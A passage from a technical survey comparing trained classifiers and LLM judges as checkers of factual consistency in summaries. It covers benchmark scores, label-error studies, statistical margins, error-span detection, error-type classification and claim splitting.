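Jev moves up to second on summaries, and Clef is first on answers. The model d1-ultra ties with Decider for last on summaries but is second on answers. Most of these changes in rank mean little, since the six models are within 1.6 points of each other on summaries. The exception is the smaller Nimble, which trails the other five by more than two points on answers but does as well on summaries as models three times its size. Someone who only checks summaries may not need the larger Nimble.

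Every model scores three to five points lower on the summaries than its overall average, mainly because of low scores on the CNN/DailyMail set. Each claim in that set is a whole summary of several sentences, usually with at most one wrong detail.

The leaderboard doesn't show whether training or prompting works better, because decision models use both. Perplexity and Cloudflare both started from general LLMs, and *XDecideBench* (2026) identifies the one underlying Clef as Qwen3.8-27B. Nimble is even closer to an LLM judge. According to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), its prompt lists the possible answers under short codes, and its output is the underlying LLM's own scores for which code comes next. The leading models are also new, while the Claude and GPT-4o scores date from 2024, so the leaderboard overstates the current advantage of decision models over LLM judges.

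### Jev against GPT-6 Astra

Do Rosario and Atef made a more up-to-date comparison by giving Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims, 45 from each of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets. Human annotators had labelled 297 of the claims as supported and 198 as unsupported. Averaged over the datasets, balanced accuracy was 73.27% for Jev and 73.83% for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

GPT-6 Astra and Jev are tied on accuracy, but the comparison is imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's. Some datasets contribute very few unsupported claims, only four in RAGTruth's case. Changing one verdict on those four would move the overall average by more than a point, which is about twice the gap between the models.

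Small changes in the procedure moved the scores by more than the gap. In an earlier run on the same claims, Jev gave a different verdict on seven of them and scored 72.44%. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) cites a similar result, in which 4 of 510 Jev labels changed on an identical repeat. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.06% before Do Rosario and Atef added wrong names to the list of errors in its prompt, so Jev would have scored higher than GPT-6 Astra with the original prompt.

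The two models make different errors, and here the sample is large enough to be informative:

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted (of 297) | 243 (81.8%) | 218 (73.4%) |
| Unsupported claims accepted (of 198) | 46 (23.2%) | 28 (14.1%) |
| Correct verdicts (of 495) | 395 (79.8%) | 388 (78.4%) |

Both models wrongly accepted the same 24 unsupported claims. Jev alone accepted another 22, and GPT-6 Astra alone another 4. Jev's error rate on unsupported claims is therefore 9.1 points higher (95% interval 4.6 to 13.6), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra's strictness also led it to reject more supported claims, 79 compared with Jev's 54.

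At these rates, if 90 of 100 claims were supported, as might be true of a good summariser, Jev would pass about two of the ten unsupported claims and wrongly reject 16 of the supported ones. GPT-6 Astra, which is stricter, would pass between one and two unsupported claims and wrongly reject 24 supported ones. It would therefore catch about one more error but raise eight more false alarms.

This difference in strictness probably reflects the settings as much as the models. A user can make Jev stricter by raising the threshold on its probability, and changing the prompt can have a similar effect on an LLM judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested recent LLM judges on a task other than summaries. A longer prompt with examples cut the share of errors that were lenient from 81% to 52%, while accuracy barely changed (96.0%, compared with 96.6% for the basic prompt).

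There are several reasons for caution about this test. Do Rosario and Atef both work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a product that verifies claims and is a paying customer of both models' makers. They state that neither maker had any part in the study, and they have released all the predictions. As with the leaderboard, either model may have seen the public labels in training. Do Rosario and Atef also ran a small MiniCheck model on the same claims. It scored 61.6%, more than 13 points below its published result on the benchmark's test set. They could not tell whether their adaptation of the software was at fault, so they excluded the model, which leaves the comparison without a trained classifier.

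### A current LLM on the summaries alone

The checker that Hobbs and Hinson sell combines two commercial decision models with a frontier LLM, and they measured each of the three alone. They don't name the models. On a sample of 2,992 claims from the LLM-AggreFact test set, the results resemble those for Jev and GPT-6 Astra:

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
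|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Again the overall scores are close, and the LLM is the stricter judge. Separating the datasets changes the picture. On the four summary sets the LLM averages 77.6%, while the decision models average 74.1% and 72.1%. On the other seven sets its lead is less than a point. (The dataset scores for the decision models come from the full test set of 29,320 claims, and those for the LLM from the sample, so the gaps are approximate.)

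The scores for Jev and GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra averages 70.5% on the four summary sets and Jev 64.6%, while Jev leads on the other seven sets, 78.2% to 75.7%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the summary sets contain only 47 unsupported claims, and most of the gap comes from the CNN/DailyMail set, which contains seven of them. But the same pattern in two separate tests makes it more believable that a frontier LLM is the better checker of summaries.

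The decision models accept too much inconsistent text. On the full CNN/DailyMail set, Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models accepted 97% and 98% of the consistent summaries but rejected only 37% and 33% of the inconsistent ones. On LLM summaries of broadcast interviews, judged one sentence at a time, they rejected 47% and 43% of the unsupported sentences. A user relying on either model at its default threshold would miss more than half of the errors in material of this kind. A higher threshold would catch some of these errors, and there is room to raise it because both models have few false alarms at the default.

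### Other tests of current models

Few other studies compare the newest models with human labels on summaries. The closest is *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), in which people annotated 120 summaries of six kinds of conversation, written by 20 LLMs. GPT-4o, which the study calls the previous best judge, had an agreement score with the annotators of 0.774 on verifying facts and 0.935 on the separate task of matching facts.

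*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested newer judges on a related task, checking text that LLMs had written from structured data. The researchers labelled 540 texts by hand to tune the prompt and another 108 to test it. They then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the human labels. They chose Kimi K3 as their main judge, even though they had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek, which should have given DeepSeek any advantage. The most prominent LLM is therefore not always the best judge, and a few hundred labelled examples are enough to compare the candidates.

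Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also chose the judges for *DocScope* by comparing them with people. DocScope has 1,124 questions about long PDF documents, and each answer must come with the pages, regions and facts that support it. GPT-5.5 judges whether a model has pointed to the right regions. Qwen3.6-Plus judges whether the final answer is right and whether the extracted facts agree with evidence that human annotators marked, which is close to a consistency check. On final answers, Qwen3.6-Plus's ROC-AUC against human verdicts was 13.5 to 15.0 points higher than an older automatic scoring method's. But deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing is easier than searching a document for support, so the gain may not carry over to summaries.

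Wording can matter as much for a decision model as for an LLM judge. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used Jev to find unsupported statements in responses that a small Llama model had written from RAGTruth's sources. Jev's ROC-AUC rose from 78.8 with a general question about whether something was wrong to 88.0 with a specific question about faithfulness to the source. However, the specific question came from the prompt of an LLM judge that apparently also supplied the labels, so some of the improvement may only reflect closer agreement with that judge. The judge made at least one error, overlooking a death toll of 224 that was not in the source.

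## How far can the human labels be trusted?

A checker's accuracy is measured against human labels, but annotators make mistakes, and some claims have no clearly right answer. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, in a sample with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, a perfect checker would score 90%, and a true gap of five percentage points between two checkers would shrink to four. Random errors make differences harder to detect but don't favour either checker. Systematic errors are more harmful because they favour checkers that make the same mistakes as the annotators.

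### Rechecking 1,749 labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 14 benchmarks: the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact and two that require more complex reasoning, Hover and CoverBench. They drew 1,749 examples, with about equal numbers of each label, and narrowed them down in three steps.

1. Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one of them contradicted the human label on 40% of the examples.
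2. A smaller LLM, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether each explanation covered the whole statement, led logically to its verdict and took only justified steps. Explanations for 344 examples passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and decided whether the LLM's reasoning was right and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both reviewers found the LLM's reasoning right and saw nothing to debate, the human label counted as wrong. If both found it wrong and saw nothing to debate, the example counted as an LLM error. All other examples counted as ambiguous. The reviewers at first agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so they rechecked many of the disagreements to correct slips. They ended up with 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 LLM errors. So when an LLM made a well-argued objection to a human label, it was clearly wrong only about one time in five.

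Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document mentions a photographer called Richardson, and the statement is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the statement has it apologising. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The verdict depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United. |
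| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement has "around 198". |
| Other | 2.5% | |

An LLM accepted the Red Devils statement because it recognized both names, while an annotator who doesn't follow football might reasonably reject it. But the weight example hardly seems ambiguous. One reviewer's doubt was enough to put an example in this group, so the 159 examples probably include some that most careful readers would label the same way.

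Together, the wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full benchmarks, partly because they had filtered the examples beforehand. They had given an LLM each statement without its document and discarded those it classified as unclear, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." In a test on 100 examples from each dataset, this filter removed 71 from each of the two TofuEval sets and 85 from RAGTruth. Many such statements are easy to check against the document, so the cleaned data leave out much of what a summary checker normally has to handle.

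### How cleaning changed the ranking

The 1,590 examples that remained after the corrections and removals form ClearFacts, and the 159 ambiguous ones form GrayFacts. The scores below are macro F1 for the top six of the nine checkers ranked. Macro F1 is close to balanced accuracy when the two labels are about equally common. The two R1 models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on output from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

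| Checker | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen (32B) | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama (70B) | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) | 7.5 |

After the labels were cleaned, Bespoke-MiniCheck, the only trained classifier in the comparison, went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. That is a large change, but the classifier's exact rank means little because it scores about the same as R1-Llama and Qwen 2.5 on the cleaned labels.

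Seo and colleagues also found that worked examples helped eleven of the twelve LLMs they tested. With nine examples in the prompt, o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best score, and GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3. Four other sets of examples gave GPT-4o between 86.4 and 87.4, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular set. In 2023, Luo and colleagues found that examples didn't reliably help GPT-3.5-Turbo, and newer models may make better use of them.

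However, the prompt with examples also had stricter instructions, which may explain some of the improvement. Under those instructions, the model had to reject a statement if any information was missing from the document, while the prompt without examples allowed anything "strongly implied".

Bespoke-MiniCheck did worst on CoverBench and Hover. To see whether training data could fix this weakness, Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 examples that require several steps of reasoning. An LLM took a fact from a Wikipedia article, asked a question about it, answered the question from another article, and repeated the process to build a chain. It then wrote a statement that depended on the whole chain. Removing some of the articles or changing a detail produced the unsupported examples.

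ClearCheck is an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on these examples and ANLI. It scored 66.0 on CoverBench and 81.0 on Hover, compared with 58.5 and 75.6 for the same model trained on ANLI alone. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, which include all the summaries, it scored 81.1, compared with 80.8. This training seems to help with chains of evidence but do little for ordinary summary checking.

### Did the method favour LLMs?

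As a precaution, Seo and colleagues didn't rank the four LLMs that had picked out the suspect labels, and they changed a label only when two people agreed that it was wrong. But excluding those four doesn't remove the advantage of similar models. OpenAI made o1, which was ranked, as well as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were excluded, and the three may well judge summaries in similar ways. Bespoke-MiniCheck wasn't used to pick out suspect labels. If it alone disagreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed the example, and its correct verdict still counted as an error.

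The GrayFacts scores show how strong this selection is. An example could enter GrayFacts only if an LLM had contradicted its label, so similar LLMs were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label ambiguous cases in different ways, which may also be true. But selection alone could explain why o1 scored 9.4 while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and the classifier scored 30.9. Removing these examples from the benchmark therefore raises o1's score more than the classifier's.

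The reviewers also read the LLM's explanation before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, with a warning not to trust it fully.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) describes a better-controlled review. Four LLMs relabeled 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE*. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the LLMs' combined label differed from the original, without seeing either label. On the one summary dataset, Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries, the labels differed on about 63 examples, and the reviewers agreed with the LLMs on 27. At least 17% of the 160 original labels were therefore wrong, but the original annotators were right in most of the cases reviewed.

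The corrections still changed the ranking considerably. Over the four datasets, GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine models as its ROC-AUC increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa, a small classifier, fell from second to eighth. GPT-4 had helped to flag the labels, but GPT-4o gained almost as much (0.81 to 0.91) without having done so. DeBERTa had trained on other examples from the same four datasets with their original labels, so it had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. A classifier trained this way has an unfair advantage until the test labels are corrected.

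### Errors that nobody flagged

A review of the labels that LLMs dispute can't find a mistake that the LLMs share with the annotators. If a summary has a wrong date and both the annotators and the LLMs miss it, the label stays "supported". The LLMs are then scored as correct, while a checker that catches the error is scored as wrong.

The prompt given to the LLMs also affects which labeling mistakes they find. Seo and colleagues told their LLMs to accept what the document strongly implies, so the LLMs would mostly have flagged labels that were too strict. Cleaning reduced the unsupported examples in their data from 869 to 693 and raised the supported ones from 872 to 897. Among the CNN/DailyMail summaries, the unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21.

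In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a prompt that asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote any unsupported words. After they reviewed 141 disputed labels from two sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries, the share of inconsistent summaries rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in one set and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% in the other.

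Atasoy and colleagues showed their reviewers the original label and the LLMs' reasons. When both LLMs reported an error that the annotators had missed, the reviewers sided with the LLMs in 43 of 44 cases. When both LLMs passed a summary that the annotators had failed, the reviewers sided with the LLMs in 27 of 40. An error is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but a plausible complaint may also persuade people to be stricter. The team did not recheck the labels that both LLMs agreed with, which made up more than 80% of each set.

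Other evidence confirms that annotators overlook errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reviews DeFacto, an existing set of annotated summaries. The researchers corrected the annotations themselves, then asked an LLM to suggest further errors and checked its suggestions. The number of annotated errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

Annotators may miss errors partly because they judge a summary as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five LLMs check summaries sentence by sentence. They then looked for summaries that people had passed but in which each LLM had rejected at least one sentence, not necessarily the same one. These made up 2% of the passed CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact, but 40% of those in a mixture of its other datasets. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five LLMs had rejected, drawn from four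 benchmarks, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. Some people evidently pass a summary that is mostly right, although a single error makes it inconsistent under the strict definition, so a checker that applies the definition correctly disagrees with their label.

Nobody knows how many errors escape both people and LLMs. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, provide indirect evidence that the two groups struggle with different summaries. They compared human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries with those of 17 small LLMs, and measured how far each group's ratings strayed from what the summary's overall quality and the raters' strictness would predict. The two groups' deviations barely correlated (0.09). That is mildly reassuring, since an LLM may do well where people have trouble. But this measure can't detect an error that all the raters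 overlook, such as a wrong date, because it doesn't make their ratings stray.

A fairer review would draw labels at random, including those that nobody disputes, and hide both the original label and the checkers' verdicts from the reviewers. It would also take longer. At the four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues report, one person would need about 117 hours to review all 1,749 examples.

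### FaithBench and its hard cases

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) also used disagreement to select examples, but it was disagreement among checkers. They took passages that ten LLMs had summarised and ran five checkers on the summaries: TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-open, an older NLI model, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They kept passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 66, with 660 summaries, and a later release has 75. They wanted annotators to spend their time on difficult cases, since existing checkers can already find the obvious errors.

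Eleven annotators, most of them experts in the field, marked the doubtful words in each summary as unwanted, benign or questionable, and FaithJudge later put these labels in its prompts. The categories are hard to apply consistently. The annotators labeled it benign to call *Finding Dory* a film, although the word was not in the passage. But when a passage from February 2020 mentioned 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries, they labeled it unwanted to call them cases of "the disease", an addition many readers would have thought just as harmless. They labeled it questionable to describe a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late as "almost 3 hours" late.

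The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 with questionable as a third category. All three values are below the conventional threshold of 0.8, even though the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 for some of the material.

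The checkers' balanced accuracies were close to chance. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o with 56.3%. TrueTeacher scored 54.2%, three small MiniCheck models scored between 50.5% and 55.0%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%.

Much of this follows from how the summaries were selected. Suppose five checkers judge 1,000 summaries. They all agree on 800 and are right about 720 of those. They split on the other 200, and each checker is right about 100. Each checker is 82% accurate overall but would score 50% on a benchmark made up of only the 200 disputed summaries. When checkers split on a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong, so five checkers can't average more than 80% accuracy on such summaries.

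This arithmetic doesn't apply to GPT-4-Turbo or MiniCheck, which weren't used in the selection. They probably scored badly because the same cases are difficult for them. FaithBench scores therefore don't measure accuracy on ordinary summaries, as Bao and colleagues warn. Its error rates for summarisers, such as the 39% of GPT-4o's summaries with an unwanted error, don't apply to ordinary summaries either.

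FaithBench and ClearFacts both used GPT-4o to help select their examples. GPT-4o scores 56.3% on FaithBench, which kept the disputed summaries, and 83.3 macro F1 on ClearFacts, which corrected or removed disputed labels. The datasets differ in other ways too, but because of how their examples were selected, neither score is a good estimate of how GPT-4o would do on a random sample of summaries.

### How large a gap means something?

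Published 95% intervals show how much of a gap could be due to the particular claims in a test. Hobbs and Hinson, for example, compared their combined system with its components.

| Comparison | Claims | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson: system against each decision model | 29,320 | ±0.9 points |
| Hobbs and Hinson: system against the frontier LLM | 2,992 | ±1.0 |
| Do Rosario and Atef: Jev against GPT-6 Astra | 495 | ±5.0 |
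| Hobbs and Hinson: system's own score on CNN/DailyMail summaries | 558 | ±6.6 |

The margins of about one point are probably too narrow for most comparisons. A system shares many errors with its own components, and these cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. But for two unrelated checkers, each with a margin of about one point, the margin on the difference between their scores could be as large as 1.5 points.

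Testing both checkers on the same claims doesn't guarantee a small margin of error on the difference between their scores. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, that margin was no smaller than the margin on each model's own score. They attribute this to the benchmark's average, which gives equal weight to eleven small sets of claims.

So a gap needs to exceed about 1.5 points on the full LLM-AggreFact test set, five points on a sample of about 500 claims, and at least seven on the CNN/DailyMail summaries alone. These thresholds assume that the labels are right. Cleaning the labels moved o1 by 4.9 points relative to Bespoke-MiniCheck, and reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over o1 from 3.3 points to 0.6. Testing more claims wouldn't remove such shifts if the labels had the same faults.

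A gap of less than about five points between a trained classifier and an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even in a large test, unless someone has rechecked the labels without favouring either. GPT-4o's lead of three to four points over Bespoke-MiniCheck in Tamber and colleagues' comparison is in this range. Correcting overly strict labels would probably increase that lead, while finding errors that both the annotators and GPT-4o missed would reduce it. Label errors on the scale found so far are far too small to explain TrueTeacher's deficit of more than 20 points on LLM summaries.

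## Can a checker say what is wrong, and where?

An editor who learns only that a summary is inconsistent still has to find the error. In the invented summary of the Tarnbury article, engineers had found cracks in six of the bridge's supports, but the article has only two. A more informative checker could do any of four things:

- mark the faulty words, here "six"
- name the type of error, here a wrong detail about the supports
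- give a verdict on each fact, and reject only the number of cracked supports
- grade how serious the error is

A classifier such as TrueTeacher or MiniCheck outputs one score for each text it receives. Users can trace an error to a sentence or claim by submitting them one at a time, but the classifier can't mark the wrong words or name the type of error unless its developers train it on examples with those labels. An LLM judge can attempt all of these tasks from a prompt, and can also quote the source, explain the error and suggest a correction. On real summaries, both kinds of checker make many mistakes at this level of detail.

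### Error types and span labels

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors into seven types. Its examples all misreport one short text, in which the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014. To make the vaccine, scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then ran trials. The scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely in the year the text was written, although trials have begun.

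| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | Who or what is involved, or a detail about them | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or other reference points to | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with no earlier mention of scientists |
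| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | Scientists show successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | The source lacks the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammatical | The sentence makes no sense | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Only about 1% of the errors in the 2,250 summaries, all written by older systems, fitted none of the error types. But people often disagree about which type applies. Three annotators labelled each sentence, and 91% of their labels for whether it was factual matched the majority label. When all three agreed that a sentence was wrong, only 74% of their labels for the type of error matched the majority label.

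RAGTruth's annotators marked spans (stretches of faulty words) and gave each span one of four labels. The labels separate contradictions from additions, and evident errors from subtle ones. These examples come from Niu and colleagues:

| Label | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road. | A team airlifted them. |
| Subtle conflict | The law denies protection to "disparaging" trademarks. | It denies protection to "disqualified" ones. |
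| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968. | They later reconciled. |
| Subtle baseless information | A restaurant has an "amazing happy hour". | The happy hour runs daily from 4 to 7 pm. |

The line between evident and subtle errors is unclear, since many readers would call invented opening hours a plain fabrication. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of spans.

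### Finding the faulty words

RAGTruth scores a checker by how many characters its spans share with the annotators' spans. Precision is the share of the checker's marked characters that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the checker marked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This measure can give a low score to a checker that has found the error. Suppose an annotator marks "six" in the bridge summary and a checker marks "six of its supports". The checker's recall is 100%, but its precision is 3/19, or 16%, and its F1 is 27%. Some errors also have no natural span, because several words together create the false meaning.

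*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* has LLMs write a one-sentence description of each error. GPT-4o then matches these to a list of descriptions written by people. This tests the explanations as well as the verdicts, because a model gets no credit for objecting to the wrong detail. Compared with matches made by people, GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 95% and a recall of 92%.

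Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when it reasoned step by step, with an F1 of 67%. It missed about a third of the real errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were not real. Four LLMs averaged 60%, but only 55% when they had to split each summary into facts and check them separately.

The errors that all four models missed most often were true details that the source doesn't contain. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the judge caught 88.1% of them, so it had probably accepted the originals because they were true. Many of the false alarms were about facts that the source implies but doesn't state. Others were about information that the summary left out, although the prompt told the models to check only what the summary included.

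Asking the model to list errors also improved its yes-or-no verdict. Counting a summary as inconsistent if the model listed at least one error gave a higher F1 than asking directly whether the summary was consistent. When asked directly, the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Having to list every error may make a model check the summary more thoroughly.

For trained models that mark spans, the usual baseline is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth in 2024. These are the character-level results on news summaries:

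| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | 14.7% | 65.4% | 24.1% |
| Llama 2 (13B), trained on RAGTruth | 52.4% | 30.8% | 38.8% |

The trained model had a higher F1 than GPT-4-Turbo but missed more than two-thirds of the faulty text. Its training data gave it an advantage by showing how many words RAGTruth's annotators tend to mark, information GPT-4-Turbo lacked.

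RAGTruth's annotators seem to have missed many errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second round of annotation on 408 of the dataset's answers and summaries raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The tenfold increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as overlooked errors. So some of the text that GPT-4-Turbo was counted wrong for marking in 2024 may have been faulty.

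This also matters for newer detectors, because most learn from RAGTruth's original spans. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses them for training and testing. *SOPO* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with the span F1 as the reward. On a response without marked errors, the model gets the full reward for marking nothing and zero for marking even one word. If the annotators overlooked an error in that response, the training penalizes the model for finding it.

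*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) points out that RAGTruth's spans also don't record which part of the source shows that the marked words are wrong. Without that record, nobody can use the dataset to test whether a checker quotes the right evidence. *Retromorphic Testing* has since provided a version that includes the contradicting passages.

### Naming the type of error

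The best published scores for naming error types come from a trained model. For *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write claims that a document supports, then plant one error of a chosen type in each. The LLM that planted the error also explained it, so every example came with a justification and a correction. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 15,660 examples to quote the evidence, name the error type, explain the error and correct it.

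The test set has 519 claims from the same process, which people checked by hand. It uses FRANK's types without the grammatical one. These are the shares of claims of each type that three checkers labelled correctly:

| Type | GPT-4o, one example in the prompt | GPT-5, no example | InFi-Checker (Llama version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 84.7% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Entity | 61.9% | 57.1% | 90.5% |
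| Circumstance | 44.8% | 62.1% | 79.3% |
| Coreference | 75.0% | 42.2% | 95.3% |
| Discourse link | 0% | 16.7% | 86.7% |
| Out of article | 94.7% | 60.5% | 100% |
| No error | 91.7% | 41.3% | 89.3% |
| Average | 64.7% | 49.1% | 90.9% |

GPT-4o scored zero for discourse links but may have noticed some of these errors, because a model that notices a reversed cause but labels it a predicate error gets no credit. The trained model has learned how this dataset distinguishes the error types, which a short prompt can't fully convey. GPT-5 had a different problem, reporting errors in well over half of the correct claims.

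InFi-Checker's lead depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek-V3.2 planted the errors instead, the trained models averaged about 81%, still far ahead of the best prompted model, o3, at 45%. On FRANK's summaries, which contain real errors, Bai and colleagues could compare only yes-or-no verdicts, because one summary can have several types of error. Balanced accuracy on those verdicts was 77.2% for the Qwen version of InFi-Checker, 76.5% for GPT-5, and 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with one example in its prompt. The 91% figure is therefore good evidence that the model recognises errors of the kind it trained on, but weak evidence that it can classify the errors in ordinary summaries.

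Bai and colleagues used another LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, to check some of InFi-Checker's explanations. Gemini found faults in about 5% of the quoted evidence and 1% to 2% of the corrections. But it checked only cases where InFi-Checker had named the right error type and sentence, and it did not grade the written justifications. People checked 100 of the training examples, but the published error rates for the model's own explanations are based on Gemini's assessments.

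Writing the explanations made the model more accurate. Without the justification and correction, the Llama version's average fell from 90.9% to 75.0%. But an explanation may not give the real reason for a verdict, and misleading cues in a prompt can distort both an LLM judge's answer and its explanation.

Results on real summaries are much lower. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, wrote a prompt called FacTax that defines five error types, and used it to ask an LLM which of them a summary contains. On faulty summaries of dialogues, GPT-4o named at least one correct type 76.3% of the time, but gave exactly the right set only 9.8% of the time. It often listed all the right types but added wrong ones. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 that they trained on existing datasets gave exactly the right set 15.8% of the time.

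FacTax was more useful for the overall verdict. Compared with a plain yes-or-no prompt, asking GPT-3.5-Turbo about error types raised balanced accuracy from 60.0% to 69.0% on CNN/DailyMail summaries and from 69.4% to 72.2% on BBC summaries, but lowered it from 66.9% to 62.8% on dialogue summaries.

### Errors that come from splitting

In a claim-by-claim check, the list of facts can be wrong before the checker has judged anything.

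Checking a summary one sentence at a time can remove context the checker needs. In "It will last about ten weeks", "it" could mean the repairs or something else if the checker can't see the previous sentence. Xu and colleagues found that single sentences did not always work best, because their pronouns had nothing to refer to, so they settled on pieces of about 30 words.

The splitter can also leave a fact out. It might reduce "Engineers had found cracks in six of its supports" to "Engineers found cracks in the supports". The article supports that claim, so the summary passes without the number being checked.

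Even with a perfect list of facts, false alarms add up if every fact has to pass. A checker that judges 95% of facts correctly, with independent errors, accepts a correct ten-fact summary only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To accept 95% of such summaries, it would have to judge 99.5% of facts correctly. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since one misread passage can affect several facts, so the false alarms fall on fewer summaries.

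The finer the split, the worse this gets. At 95% accuracy, a correct text passes 66% of the time if the splitter makes eight facts of it, and 31% of the time if it makes 23. Those are roughly the averages for two of the splitters that Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared. They kept the checker fixed, always using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and changed only the splitter:

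| Splitter | Facts per text | Balanced accuracy, short texts (four sets) | Balanced accuracy, all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 22.9 | 70.4% | 64.3% |
| VeriScore's prompt, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 8.3 | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| Their own prompt, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 7.8 | 74.6% | 68.5% |
| Their own prompt, Llama 3.1 (405B) | 8.7 | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| Their trained splitter (8B) | 8.1 | 79.1% | 71.37% |

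The choice of splitter alone changed the overall result by seven points. Three of the researchers also graded a sample of the splits without knowing which method produced them. They found that FActScore's lists were complete but full of overlapping facts, and that some facts were trivial, such as a statement that a date is a date.

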